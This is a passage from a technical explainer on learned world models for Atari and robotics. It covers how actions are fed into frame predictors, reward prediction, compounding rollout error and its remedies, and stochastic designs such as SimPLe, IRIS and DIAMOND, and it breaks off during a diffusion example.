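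Memory helps when the screen doesn't show what is about to happen, as with the Space Invaders enemies that wait nine steps before moving. Similarly, the chicken in Freeway can't move for the first nine steps of a new stage, but the feedforward network sometimes predicted that it would. The feedforward network could take more frames as input, but each frame adds weights and memory use, and another delay may be longer than those frames cover.

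### Putting the action into the memory

In the recurrent network of 2015, the action comes in after the memory. With s for the memory, C for the encoder, D for the action layer and decoder together, and x and p for real and predicted frames, each step computes

s(t) = f( s(t−1), C(x(t−1)) )

p(t) = D( s(t), a(t−1) )

In a rollout, p(t−1) replaces x(t−1). The action changes the predicted frame and can affect the memory only when the encoder processes that frame at the next step. If pressing the button starts something that becomes visible five steps later, the next frame looks the same as it would have without the press, so the memory has no trace of the press.

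Chiappa and colleagues moved the action into the memory update:

s(t) = f( s(t−1), a(t−1), C(x(t−1)) )

p(t) = D( s(t) )

Their network still multiplies a transformed copy of the memory's output by values that depend on the action, as in the factored layer, and uses the result to compute the gates and the new contents of the cells. It is much smaller than the 2015 network, with 1,024 memory cells, fewer grids in the encoder and about 25 million weights.

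Under otherwise equal conditions, keeping the action out of the memory generally gave worse predictions than including it in the games with higher error. In Seaquest, that version modelled the fish around the submarine poorly, and in both Seaquest and Fishing Derby it was worse at updating the score.

They also tried multiplying the action with the encoded frame instead of the memory, multiplying it with both, and adding it as another input to the gates and cells. All of these performed about equally well, even though the last method, appending the action, had done badly in 2015. A likely reason is that LSTM gates multiply whatever passes through them, so an action added to a gate becomes part of that multiplication. Only adding the action to the frame itself, as extra planes filled with ones or zeros, did considerably worse. There the action changes only the biases of the first convolution,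 far from the layers that represent the whole screen. The advantage of multiplying that Oh and colleagues reported therefore seems to depend on what the rest of the network can do.

Adding memory cells didn't help much either. A version with 2,816 cells and about 80 million weights clearly improved predictions only for Fishing Derby, and convolutional updates gave the same gain with about 16 million weights.

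How actions are fed into the network still matters in current video models. *UniAction* (2026) compares two methods in the same large model. Both use attention, an operation that weights pieces of the input by multiplying them with each other. The first method adds new layers to bring in the action, while the second passes the action through the model's existing attention layers. With the second method, the model followed the actions better for all four types of action tested, and it had about 404 million trainable weights, compared with 640 million for the first.

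A good action layer doesn't guarantee that a model follows actions. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six robot world models trained on expert demonstrations. When the actions departed from what an expert would do, every model's error in predicting the robot arm's movement rose, by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres. This error includes a penalty for broken images. Training one of the models, CtrlWorld, on a wider range of actions lowered its overall error by 23%, with no change to the network.

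### Running on without drawing

Once the action enters the memory directly, the network can do without its own pictures. Chiappa and colleagues built such a version, the prediction-independent simulator, whose update is simply

s(t) = f( s(t−1), a(t−1) )

This version of the network takes in ten real frames to fill its memory and then needs only actions. To predict the result of 30 moves, a planner can generate just the thirtieth frame and skip the other 29. The standard version must expand 1,024 numbers into 100,800 at every step and then encode them again. The researchers estimate that skipping this work saves around 200 million arithmetic operations a step.

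When there was no real frame to encode, putting zeros in its place worked poorly over long rollouts. It worked better to feed in the memory's own output instead and to use separate weights for the phases with and without real frames, which raised the total number of weights to about 40 million. The most accurate variant had about 95 million.

The simulator without frames was usually less accurate than the standard version. When the researchers trained both on stretches of 15 predicted steps, it was much worse in the long run, and training it on stretches of 30 closed part of the gap. It was also far more sensitive to details of the network and the training. In Fishing Derby, it tended to add small fish that weren't in the game. However, it did better than the standard version in some of the difficult games.

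Drawing a frame and encoding it again may correct errors, because the decoder has learned to draw only things that look like the game. Without this loop, small errors in the memory can build up, which may explain the usual loss of accuracy. But a successful rollout without the loop is better evidence for the fourth claim, that the model encodes the game's state, because everything the network can still draw correctly after the tenth frame must have been in its memory or have followed from the actions.

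### Predicting the reward

Planning also requires predicting the reward for each action. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction*, Leibfried, Kushman and Hofmann (2017) added reward prediction to the 2015 feedforward network, using greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. Their extra layer takes the changed code g and outputs the probabilities of a negative, zero or positive reward. The model therefore predicts how often the player scores, but treats small and large rewards the same.

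For each predicted step, training minimises

(squared error of the frame) + λ · (−ln q)

where q is the probability the network gave to the reward that actually came. The second term is 0.11 if q is 0.9 and 2.3 if q is 0.1. The weight λ sets how much the reward counts against the picture. Of the four values they tried on Ms Pacman, 1 and 10 worked best, and they used 1.

They tested the model on 1,000 stretches of recorded play per game and compared the total predicted reward with the true total. After 51 steps, or 3.4 seconds, the total was exactly right about 80% of the time in Freeway and about 60% in Qbert. In Seaquest it had already fallen to around 40% after 26 steps. Their baseline, which draws rewards at random with the right overall frequency, is easy to beat. The Freeway result is still an achievement, because a good player scores about once in 65 steps, so a model that always predicted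 no reward would be wrong over most stretches of 51.

The model tended to predict too little reward, which Leibfried and colleagues trace to objects that appear unpredictably in Seaquest. The recorded player fires at a submarine that has just entered the real game. In the predicted game the submarine is missing or somewhere else, so the same shot hits nothing.

In Freeway, one of three training runs failed in the opposite direction. When a car hits the chicken, the chicken is knocked back even if the player is holding "up". The model predicted that the chicken would keep climbing and reach the top too early, and then predicted a series of rewards that never came. It had learned that "up" moves the chicken up, which is nearly always true, but it had not learned the exception for collisions.

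Leibfried and colleagues argue that their model is fast enough for planning in real time because it computes 26 steps in less than a second. But a player chooses an action 15 times a second, so at 26 steps a second a planner would get fewer than two predicted steps for each choice. They also cite a 2016 attempt by Fu and Hsu to plan with a similar model, which could not compete with DQN because the prediction errors compounded.

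In their last experiment, they compared the jointly trained network with two alternatives: separate networks for frames and rewards, and a reward layer that used a code trained only on frames. The separate networks did as well as the joint one but needed many more weights. The reward layer on the frame-only code did clearly worse in every game except Seaquest, although they ran this comparison only once per game. A code that produces good frames may therefore lack some of the information that determines the score, or hold it in a form that a single layer cannot use.

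## Training the model to run on its own predictions

A network trained only to predict one step ahead receives only real frames during training. In a rollout, its own predictions gradually replace the real frames in its input, and after four steps no real frames are left. The predicted frames may contain small errors, such as a ball that is slightly blurred or a pixel too low. The network was not trained on frames with such errors, so its next prediction is likely to be worse. By the fiftieth step, the picture may look like nothing in the game, even if the error over a single step is tiny.

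A model with a low one-step error can still predict poorly over many steps. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared ADM, a model trained on at most three steps, with their own, trained on up to 100. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot controlled mostly by an expert program, ADM had a squared error of 0.025 after one step, less than a third of the other model's 0.082. After 16 steps, ADM's error was 5.4 and the other model's was 0.12. After 100 steps, the errors were 14.9 and 0.27.

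### How errors grow

Let d(k) be the distance in pixels between the predicted and the real ball after k steps. Write e for the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct position, and L for the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two positions. Each step stretches the old error by at most L and adds at most e:

d(k) ≤ L · d(k−1) + e

The rollout starts from real frames, so d(0) = 0, and adding up the steps gives

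d(k) ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = e (L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the last expression divides by zero, but the sum is k · e. L is called the Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proved a version of this result that also covers random environments. If the starting position is already wrong, the initial error times L^k is added, as in *SJEPA* (2026).

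For an error of 0.01 pixel a step, the bound gives these distances in pixels:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 26 |

If a model adds up to 0.01 pixels of error to the ball's position at each step, and earlier errors carry over unchanged, the ball is at most one pixel off after 100 steps. If each step also enlarges the earlier errors by 5%, the ball can be 26 pixels off, a sixth of the screen's width. The two cases are hard to distinguish after ten steps, when the maximum errors are about 0.10 and 0.13 pixels.

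These figures are upper limits. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is exact for some simple linear models, but the total error is smaller when errors in opposite directions cancel. With L = 1 and an error of 0.01 pixel per step that is equally likely to be up or down, the predicted ball is typically only 0.1 pixel from its true position after 100 steps. The error reaches the full pixel if the network draws the ball 0.01 pixel too low at every step.

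A single value of L also describes a game poorly, because L changes during play. While the ball is in flight, L is about 1, since two balls a pixel apart stay a pixel apart. At the edge of the paddle, that one-pixel difference determines whether the player returns the ball or loses the point, much as it determined whether Ms Pacman could turn at the crossroads. With L as large as it is at the paddle's edge, the bound over 100 steps is too loose to rule out any error.

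The inequality still shows what one-step training leaves out. One-step training reduces e, the model's error on real frames. L measures how differently the model continues from a flawed frame and from the correct one, and one-step training never compares the two continuations. (The proof also works with the game's own L, but then e must be the model's error on states it has predicted, which one-step training doesn't measure either.) If training could bring the model's L down to 0.95, the distance would stay within 0.2 pixel however long the rollout.

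Li and colleagues point out another mismatch, that one-step training gives errors at every step the same weight even though early errors can grow more. With L = 1.05, an error in the first of 100 steps can grow 125-fold by the end, while an error in the last step doesn't grow at all.

### The multi-step loss of 2015

Oh and colleagues therefore trained their networks on short rollouts. For each starting point t in the recording, the network predicts K frames in a row, using its own predictions as input, and training minimises

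(1/2K) Σt ( ‖p(t+1) − x(t+1)‖² + … + ‖p(t+K) − x(t+K)‖² )

Each term is the squared error of one predicted frame. With K = 3, training computes how each weight affected the errors of p5, p6 and p7, including its effect on later frames through earlier ones. Training can therefore change a weight because of a flaw in p5 that mainly increases the error of p7.

The training had three phases:

| Steps predicted (K) | Weight updates | Learning rate | Examples per update, feedforward | Examples per update, recurrent |
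|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 0.0001 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 million | 0.00001 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 million | 0.00001 | 8 | 4 |

The researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, by 10% every 100,000 updates. In the first phase, the feedforward network processed 48 million examples, or nearly a hundred passes through the recording. Each later phase amounted to about 16 passes.

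One reviewer asked whether the gradual increase from one to five steps was necessary. Oh and colleagues replied that it stabilised training. They said that training on five steps from scratch led to a much higher squared error, especially for the recurrent network, but gave no figures. This is probably because an untrained network's first prediction is noise, so at the second step it has to predict the next frame from noise.

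Five steps last a third of a second, but the researchers tested rollouts of 100 steps and more. Their method works only if what the network learns from flaws in its first five predicted frames also helps it handle the flaws at step 80. For their exploration experiment, which needed just the next frame, they trained a separate, smaller network only on single steps.

### Hallucinated replay

Erik Talvitie proposed a related method, hallucinated replay, in 2014. The model and the real environment start in the same state and receive the same actions. After two steps, say, the environment is in state s3 and the model is in a slightly different state, z3. Ordinary training would teach the model to predict the environment's next state, s4, from s3, but hallucinated replay teaches it to predict s4 from z3, so that it learns to correct for its own errors. Unlike the multi-step loss, this method treats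 z3 as a fixed input and does not adjust the earlier prediction that produced it.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) uses Shooter, a small game of Talvitie's own design, to explain why a model needs training to run on its own predictions. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. The player loses one point per shot and gains ten per hit, plus ten more for hitting the column that contains the target's bullseye, which moves from side to side. The model predicts each pixel from the 7 by 7 pixels around it in the current image. When the bullseye is in the centre, a single image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model can't reliably predict its next position. The model can predict everything else perfectly.

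A wrong prediction produces a picture that the game never shows, such as a target with a misplaced bullseye. The model with the lowest possible one-step error has never trained on such pictures, so it makes more mistakes in the next one. After a few steps its predicted targets fall apart, and the model is useless for planning. Another model of the same kind makes the same mistakes on real images and so has the same one-step error. But it still predicts sensibly from flawed images, which keeps its targets intact.

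Talvitie's theorem concerns a planner that tries an action in the model, continues with other moves and adds up the reward. Let V be the average difference between the model's total and the real one. M is the largest reward for a single step, T is the number of steps in the rollout, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Write h(t) for the probability that the model, starting from its own state at step t, misses the real next state, and o(t) for the same probability when it starts from the real state. Then

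V ≤ 2M Σ γ^t h(t) ≤ (2M / (1 − γ)) Σ (γ^t − γ^T) o(t)

with both sums running from t = 1 to T − 1. The middle expression measures self-correction and the last one measures one-step error. Because the middle expression is never larger, Talvitie concludes that the ability to self-correct is more closely tied to performance in control. (The error of the whole rollout gives a tighter bound still, but is hard to minimise directly.)

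Suppose two models each miss 1% of next states when they start from real ones, with γ = 0.9 and T = 15 as in his experiment. The first recovers from a mistake at once and is just as accurate from a flawed state. The second never recovers. The one-step bound on V is 0.81M for both, while the self-correction bound is 0.14M for the first and 0.78M for the second. The one-step bound is therefore nearly the same as if neither model ever recovered. The theorem compares upper limits, however, and a particular model may plan better or worse than its limit suggests.

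The result requires a deterministic environment and a "blind" policy, which chooses actions without using the state. In Talvitie's example of why, a coin lands heads in the environment and tails in a perfect model, then stays as it fell. Hallucinated replay would treat the model's next prediction, tails, as an error and train the model to turn tails into heads. The same thing can happen in a deterministic game if a player chooses actions at random separately in the game and in the model.

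Standard Atari games meet the first condition, but sticky actions would violate it. Random moves meet the second, but DQN chooses its moves based on the screen, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the 2015 training. In that training, both the game and the network received the recorded action, which avoids the coin problem. Talvitie notes a drawback to this approach, which is that the network may get no training on the combinations of screen and action that arise when a player reacts to predicted frames.

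In the Shooter experiment, the planner ran 50 random rollouts of 15 steps for each action. Each round of training added 500 rollouts, and Talvitie averaged the scores over 50 trials. When the bullseyes moved, models trained only on real states were useless to the planner, while hallucinated training led to good play. With fixed bullseyes, where a perfect model is possible, ordinary training did better because hallucinated training still included noisy inputs.

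The successful version used a separate model for each step of the rollout. When Talvitie used one model for all steps, it did well at first, but its performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer, even though a perfect model was possible. If the targets vanish from a predicted image, training teaches the model that targets can appear out of nowhere. The next round of predicted images is then worse, and the cycle repeats. Shorter training rollouts gave better results in this experiment. The 2015 networks ran the same risk because each used one set of weights for every step, but limiting their training rollouts to five steps may have protected them.

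Flawed states also make rewards harder to predict. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018), Talvitie asks what reward a model should predict for a garbled image of an exploding target. The real game never produces such an image, so even a reward function that is perfect for the game could assign it any value. He therefore trained the reward predictor on the model's own states, with the real rewards as targets. This sometimes improved planning dramatically.

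### Real frames or predicted frames: the comparison of 2017

Chiappa and colleagues tested systematically how much of the training should run on predictions. They distinguish observation-dependent transitions, in which the network receives the real frame, from prediction-dependent transitions, in which it receives the frame it has just predicted. In the main comparison, each training sequence began with a warm-up of ten real frames, followed by 15 steps whose errors counted. The schemes differed in what the network received during those 15 steps:

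| Prediction-dependent share | Frames received over the 15 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | Real throughout |
| 33% | 10 real, then 5 predicted |
| 0%, 20%, 33% | All real for 10,000 updates; 12 real and 3 predicted for the next 100,000; then 10 and 5 |
| 46%, alternating | Real and predicted in turn |
| 46% | 8 real, then 7 predicted |
| 67% | 5 real, then 10 predicted |
| 0%, then 100% | All real for 1,000 updates, then all predicted |
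| 100% | Predicted throughout |

They added a ninth scheme modelled on the 2015 schedule. It used ten steps on real frames, then three steps on predictions, and finally five. For each of their ten games, they tracked the squared error at steps 5, 10 and 100 during training, averaged over 10,000 test sequences.

The more consecutive steps ran on predictions, the better the long rollouts generally became. The steps had to be consecutive: the alternating 46% scheme did worse over long rollouts than the 46% scheme with its seven predicted frames in a row. In return, short-term accuracy fell and the frames became blurrier. The two extremes show the effect most clearly:

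| Game | Real frames only | Predicted frames only |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Quite accurate | Score and ball direction more accurate |
| Freeway | Good, but the chicken sometimes disappears | Chicken hardly ever disappears |
| Pong | Ball often leaves the paddle in the wrong direction | Direction much better, but the ball is blurrier and vanishes more often |
| Fishing Derby | Very poor in long rollouts | Good in long rollouts, less accurate at first |
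| Riverraid | No new scenery or objects appear | They appear, mostly in the right place |
| Seaquest | Fish vanish and no new ones arrive | Fish arrive and move more accurately, but look blurred |
| Breakout | Ball present more often, but ball and paddle misplaced | Paddle very accurate, ball almost always missing |
| Ms Pacman | Jumps to a new life after a few steps | Ghosts soon go astray |
| Qbert | Only the background remains after a few frames | Player and moving objects blurred |
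| Space Invaders | Accurate only very briefly | Bullets poorly drawn |

Seaquest and Riverraid improved most visibly, because new objects appeared only when the model's training included its own predictions. In Seaquest the new fish usually appeared in the right place, so their arrival could not have been truly random. For Breakout, Ms Pacman, Qbert and Space Invaders, training entirely on predictions lost too much detail, and the researchers preferred schemes that mixed in real frames.

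In Breakout, the scheme that lost the ball had the lowest error at step 100, because a misplaced ball adds twice as much squared error as a missing one. Squared error probably also explains much of the blur, since after 15 steps without a real frame the network can't predict exactly where a fish is and averages over the possible positions.

Chiappa and colleagues argue that using real frames during training mainly shortens the time over which each of the network's predictions affects later ones. A common view was that real frames help by correcting the network's mistakes. If a real frame arrives every other step, the network never has to predict more than two steps ahead. Over 15 steps without one, it has to learn how objects move, and it has less capacity left for their exact appearance.

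Chiappa and colleagues always got the lowest long-term error by training on predictions from the start or nearly so, whereas Oh and colleagues had found in 2015 that starting with multi-step predictions gave much worse results. In the later study, the 2015 schedule did no better than the alternating scheme. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Chiappa and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 and found that doubling it made training very unstable. Oh and colleagues used 0.0001 in their first phase, and if they used the same rate when they started with multi-step predictions, instability would not be surprising. Chiappa and colleagues also used a different network design and ten times as many training frames.

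Longer training rollouts also helped, as long as they used the model's own predictions. Raising the prediction length from 10 to 15 and then 20 steps improved long-term accuracy in most games, with the first increase helping more. Memory limits prevented the researchers from tracing errors back through more than 20 steps, so they used truncated backpropagation for longer rollouts. They ran 15 steps, updated the weights, and continued from the network's latest memory state, without tracing later errors back past that point.

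Training on two such stretches, or 30 steps, further improved long rollouts when all inputs were predictions. Using five stretches, or 75 steps, gave a smaller further improvement and badly reduced short-term accuracy in some games. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle could suddenly start moving differently. In Pong and Seaquest, the number of stretches made no difference to the 0% and 33% schemes.

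Longer training rollouts improved predictions most in Riverraid, both with the 33% scheme and with predicted frames only. With 15 prediction steps, every scheme failed after the player lost a jet, but with two 15-step stretches the network usually predicted the restart correctly. To check whether the network had only needed a longer history, the researchers tried 25 warm-up frames and 15 predictions, the same total as 10 warm-up frames and 30 predictions. This helped less, so part of the gain came from training on longer predictions. However, the models that produced good long rollouts on recorded play were more fragile when people played in them.

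### What current models do

Compounding error is still unsolved. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies and concludes that "none eliminates the problem". *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) says that more data is not enough, and adds a constraint on a video model's internal activity during training.

Some models still train on their own predictions, though they often predict an internal code instead of pixels. During training, *SkipWorld* (2026), a model for visual navigation, predicts a sequence of future codes, each from the codes it has already predicted, and compares them with the codes of the real frames. This is the fully prediction-dependent scheme of 2017, applied to codes instead of frames. Others keep the one-step loss. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one such model, LeWorldModel, which learns to predict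 only the next code from the present one and accumulates errors when a planner uses it for long rollouts.

Another method, which takes less computation, is to deliberately corrupt the real frames. Many video models use diffusion, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. In diffusion forcing, each frame of a training sequence gets its own random amount of noise, so the model learns to continue from imperfect frames without having to generate them. Zidan and colleagues report that this keeps rollouts stable well beyond the training length. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) lists diffusion forcing alongside self-forcing, which runs the model on its own output during training.

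In *Simple, Good, Fast*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025) also randomly alter their Atari training images, partly to make their model robust to its own errors. Their network takes a stack of recent frames and actions and predicts the next frame's code. A further loss keeps the codes of successive frames similar, so each step is a small change. The network learns these steps from real inputs. Without the altered images, the agent's scores fell in all five games they tested. In example rollouts of 30 steps (two seconds of play) from three games, they see no notable build-up of errors. Three examples can't establish how often this holds, but the 2017 networks trained only on real frames had lost Seaquest's fish after a few steps.

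Other designs limit how fast errors can grow. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) has its model predict the change from one state to the next and caps the size of each change by rescaling the network's internal values. The predicted state can still be wrong, but its distance from the starting point can grow only in proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a model for flying small drones, measures how errors accumulate by dividing the error of a rollout by the error the model makes when it receives real past states. Over long horizons, this ratio was lower when the model predicted codes than in the baseline.

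Planners can also keep their rollouts short and start each one from a real state, as in the branched rollouts that Zidan and colleagues describe. This avoids the problem, but each rollout predicts only a few steps ahead.

The remaining option is to skip the intermediate steps. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) predicts the state h steps ahead directly from the current state and the list of actions, and had lower error than a one-step model in Lunar Lander, a simple landing game. Li and colleagues extended the idea to 100 steps and beyond with a network that condenses the list of actions into one code. These models never take their own predictions as input, but they have to learn a harder task, because the result of 100 actions depends on the starting state in a more complicated way than the result of one.

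Their large advantage on Hopper came mainly from the training objective. When they retrained ADM, which does process the actions one after another, to predict up to 100 steps ahead, it also improved greatly. The advantage was less consistent with random actions instead of an expert's. MoSim, a model with built-in knowledge of physics, was far more accurate on Hopper after one step and about equal after 100. On Cheetah, a running robot, MoSim was less accurate after 1, 16 and 100 steps but more accurate after 200, with an error of 0.32 against 0.51.

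## Handling small objects and uncertain futures

Training on longer rollouts makes a network better at continuing from its own predicted frames. But the 2015 and 2017 networks were still trained to minimize squared error, which gives small objects little weight. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving an eight-pixel white ball off a black background adds only 8 to the total squared error. Making each of the screen's 33,600 pixels too bright by 0.0154, about four of the 255 brightness levels, adds the same amount, though hardly anyone would notice it.

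The ball has even less influence during training. The weights change according to the derivative of the error, which for each pixel is twice the difference between the predicted and real values. The absolute derivatives for the eight missing ball pixels add up to 16. If the other 33,592 pixels are all too bright by 0.01, theirs add up to 672. The background can therefore dominate the weight changes until the network predicts it almost exactly.

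Both of Oh and colleagues' networks had difficulty predicting the bullets in Space Invaders. They explained that a missing bullet produces only a small squared error, so training does little to correct it, even though a bullet can kill the player. Likewise, the 2017 networks with the lowest error after 100 steps of Breakout almost always lost the ball.

Averaging over uncertain positions can also make a ball vanish. A different loss can give small objects more weight, but it doesn't determine where an unpredictable object will be. To show the object in one place, the model has to pick one possible future and draw it. Three world models published between 2019 and 2024 do this in different ways, and each is used to train an agent that learns to play inside it.

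### SimPLe: bits that select a future

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) presented Simulated Policy Learning (SimPLe). Its frame predictor resembles the feedforward network of 2015. It takes four frames and an action and predicts the next frame and the reward. The frames have half the original height and width, so a ball that covered eight pixels covers only two. Connections from each encoder layer to the corresponding decoder layer let fine detail bypass the narrow middle of the network. The action multiplies the output of every decoder layer instead of entering at a single point.

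For each of a pixel's three colour values, the network outputs 256 probabilities, one for each possible level. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the actual level. If a pixel has a 0.1 probability of being white and is otherwise black, the network can therefore assign 0.1 to white, 0.9 to black and nothing to the greys in between.

Kaiser and colleagues also clipped the loss. For each pixel, training minimises

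max(−ln q, 0.03)

Since −ln 0.97 is about 0.03, a pixel stops influencing the weights once the network gives the correct level a probability above 97%. Most background pixels soon reach this point, and the remaining weight changes come from pixels that are still wrong, such as those of the ball. The researchers found clipping crucial, both for predicting rewards and for training an agent successfully, and they suspected that this shift away from the background was the reason. (They also clipped the squared error in versions of the network that output a single value per colour.)

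As a side effect, clipping raises the predicted probability of rare objects. If a pixel is white in 1% of cases and black otherwise, the ordinary loss is lowest when the network gives white a probability of 1%, but the clipped loss is lowest at about 3%. This is because raising the probability from 1% to 3% doesn't increase the clipped loss when the pixel is black, and reduces it when the pixel is white.

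Separate probabilities for each pixel still don't produce a ball. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten places, each of the 80 pixels involved is white with probability 0.1. Choosing the likeliest colour for every pixel gives an empty screen. Drawing each pixel at random gives eight white pixels on average, scattered over the ten places. The pixels need a common choice, which SimPLe makes with latent variables, internal quantities that nobody observes directly. Here they are 128 bits:

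1. During training, an additional network receives the real next frame and summarises it in a set of numbers.
2. The model adds random noise to these numbers and rounds them to zeros and ones.
3. The frame predictor receives the bits together with the four past frames and the action, and it predicts the next frame. Because the bits can specify which future occurred, the predictor doesn't have to average over all of them.
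4. A small LSTM learns to predict the bits in groups of eight, using the groups that came before.
5. In a rollout there is no real next frame, so the LSTM generates the bits at random according to the probabilities it has learned. The predictor then draws the future they specify.

The researchers first tried continuous numbers instead of bits. In training, these numbers were computed from the real next frame, while in a rollout they were drawn from a normal distribution. An extra term in the loss was meant to keep the training numbers close to that distribution, but its best weight varied by game and was usually between 0.001 and 0.00001. With so little weight on this term, the training numbers could drift far from the distribution, and the predictor then received numbers in a rollout unlike any it had trained on. Bits avoid this problem because the LSTM learns which combinations occur.

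Kung Fu Master shows why a model needs to choose one of several possible futures. Once the player has beaten all current opponents, the screen always shows only the player and the same background. The game then sends a new group of opponents, whose number and kind depend on memory that the screen doesn't show. SimPLe generates a group and draws it sharply, although the number of opponents often differs from that in the real game.

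Kaiser and colleagues trained agents in each model and measured how well they played the real game. They tested seven configurations on 26 games, with five runs per game. The feedforward model without latent bits was never the best, and it reached at least the median score in only 7 games. A recurrent model without bits was best in 3 games and reached the median in 13. The model with bits was best in 8 and reached the median in 16. Most of the other configurations were variants of the model with bits, using different settings. The feedforward model had the same architecture as the model with bits, apart from the bits themselves, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the bits help.

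The recurrent model's result suggests that some of the uncertainty was avoidable. A model with memory can track a hidden counter and predict the right moment for an event, whereas latent bits only allow a plausible guess. However, scores varied widely between runs. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, agents averaged −17.4 with the feedforward model and 5.2 (standard deviation 9.7) with the latent bits.

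SimPLe also worked with sticky actions. Its model learned to account for the repeated actions, and in most games the agents did about as well as they had without them.

In Pong, Freeway and Breakout, some rollouts matched the real game in every pixel for up to 50 steps, a little over three seconds. In other rollouts, the ball in Pong or Bowling split in two. This may happen when the bits don't determine the ball's position and the pixels in two places both turn white. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, the bullets still tended to disappear. The model also predicted Private Eye poorly, where nearly the whole picture changes when the player jumps from one scene to another.

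### IRIS: a frame as sixteen tokens

IRIS, the model in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022), separates drawing frames from predicting what comes next. One part converts frames into short codes and back, and the other predicts the next code.

The first part is a discrete autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of tokens and reconstructs the image from them. Its encoder turns a 64 by 64 pixel colour frame into 16 vectors and replaces each with the closest of 512 vectors in a learned table. Each token is a vector's position in the table, so a frame becomes 16 whole numbers between 1 and 512. The decoder uses these numbers to look up the 16 vectors and reconstructs the frame from them.

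The autoencoder's loss adds up the absolute differences between the real and the reconstructed pixels. Further terms keep the encoder's vectors close to those in the table, and a perceptual loss compares visual features of the two images, such as edges and textures. Since the autoencoder only copies a frame it has been given, uncertainty about the future can't blur its output. It can still lose small objects, because IRIS encodes each frame as 16 tokens from a set of 512, which amounts to 9 bits per token and 144 bits in total. Those bits have to describe the player, the enemies, the bullets and the score, for which the console itself has 1,024 bits of memory. SimPLe's 128 bits only have to select a future, because its predictor also receives the past frames.

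The second part is a transformer, the type of attention-based network behind most language models. It receives up to 20 steps of play, each with 16 frame tokens and one action token, so at most 340 tokens. For each token of the next frame, it outputs a probability for each of the 512 possible tokens. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. It also predicts the reward and whether the game ends.

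In a rollout, the transformer draws one token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the input, and then draws the next. The probability of a complete frame is therefore

q(z1, …, z16) = q(z1) · q(z2 | z1) · … · q(z16 | z1, …, z15)

where each factor also depends on the past frames and actions. Suppose the ball is equally likely to appear on the left, in the part of the picture that token 3 describes, or on the right, in the part that token 7 describes. If the model drew both tokens independently, a quarter of the frames would have two balls and another quarter would have none. Because IRIS draws token 7 after token 3, it can leave the right side empty when the ball is already on the left.

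Micheli and colleagues started four rollouts of their model from the same frame of Kung Fu Master, in which only the player is visible. Each rollout produced a different number and mix of opponents, and the first opponent vanished when the player hit it. The model could also reproduce predictable frames exactly. After training on only 120 games of Pong, it matched the path of the ball, both paddles and the change in the score, given two real frames and the recorded actions.

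Small objects remained a problem in crowded frames. In Alien, the 16-token autoencoder often erased the player, changed colours and put rewards in the wrong places. If the player is missing from the tokens, the transformer cannot predict it, however well it has learned the game. With 64 tokens per frame, the reconstructions were correct, and the agent's score rose by 36% in Alien, 121% in Asterix and 432% in Bank Heist. But 20 steps take 1,300 tokens instead of 340, and because attention compares every token with the others, the number of comparisons grows about fifteenfold.

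Drawing tokens one at a time is also slow. *M³* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by predicting all the tokens of a frame in parallel. Each token's probabilities depend on the past but not on the other tokens drawn for the same frame, so two balls or none could again appear. This is unlikely when the past nearly determines the next frame, as it often does in Atari games. Among agents that use a world model without planning, the M³ agent was the first to reach a human-level median score on Atari 100k, so parallel drawing is evidently no great obstacle to good play. But M³ also changed how the agent explores and chooses its training examples, and the score doesn't measure how often the predicted frames are inconsistent.

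### DIAMOND: removing noise in steps

The third design predicts pixels without compressing them into tokens. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) built DIAMOND, an agent whose world model uses diffusion to generate frames of 64 by 64 pixels, starting from random noise. At this size, a ball that covers eight pixels in the original Atari frame covers about one.

For each training example, the model takes the real next frame x and adds random noise n, multiplied by a noise level σ. The network D receives the noisy frame, the noise level, the last four real frames and their actions, and training minimises

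‖D(x + σn, σ, past) − x‖²

The loss is again squared error, so the best output is still an average, but now only over the frames consistent with both the past and the noisy picture. When the noise is strong, the noisy picture contains almost no information and the average is blurred. As the noise gets weaker, one future becomes more likely than the others and the average moves towards it.

A single pixel shows how this works. Write 1 for white and −1 for black, and suppose that both are equally likely. If the noisy value is y, the average of the possible true values is

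D(y) = tanh(y / σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Start at σ = 2 with a random value of 1.2:

| Noise level σ | Noisy value y | Network's estimate D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

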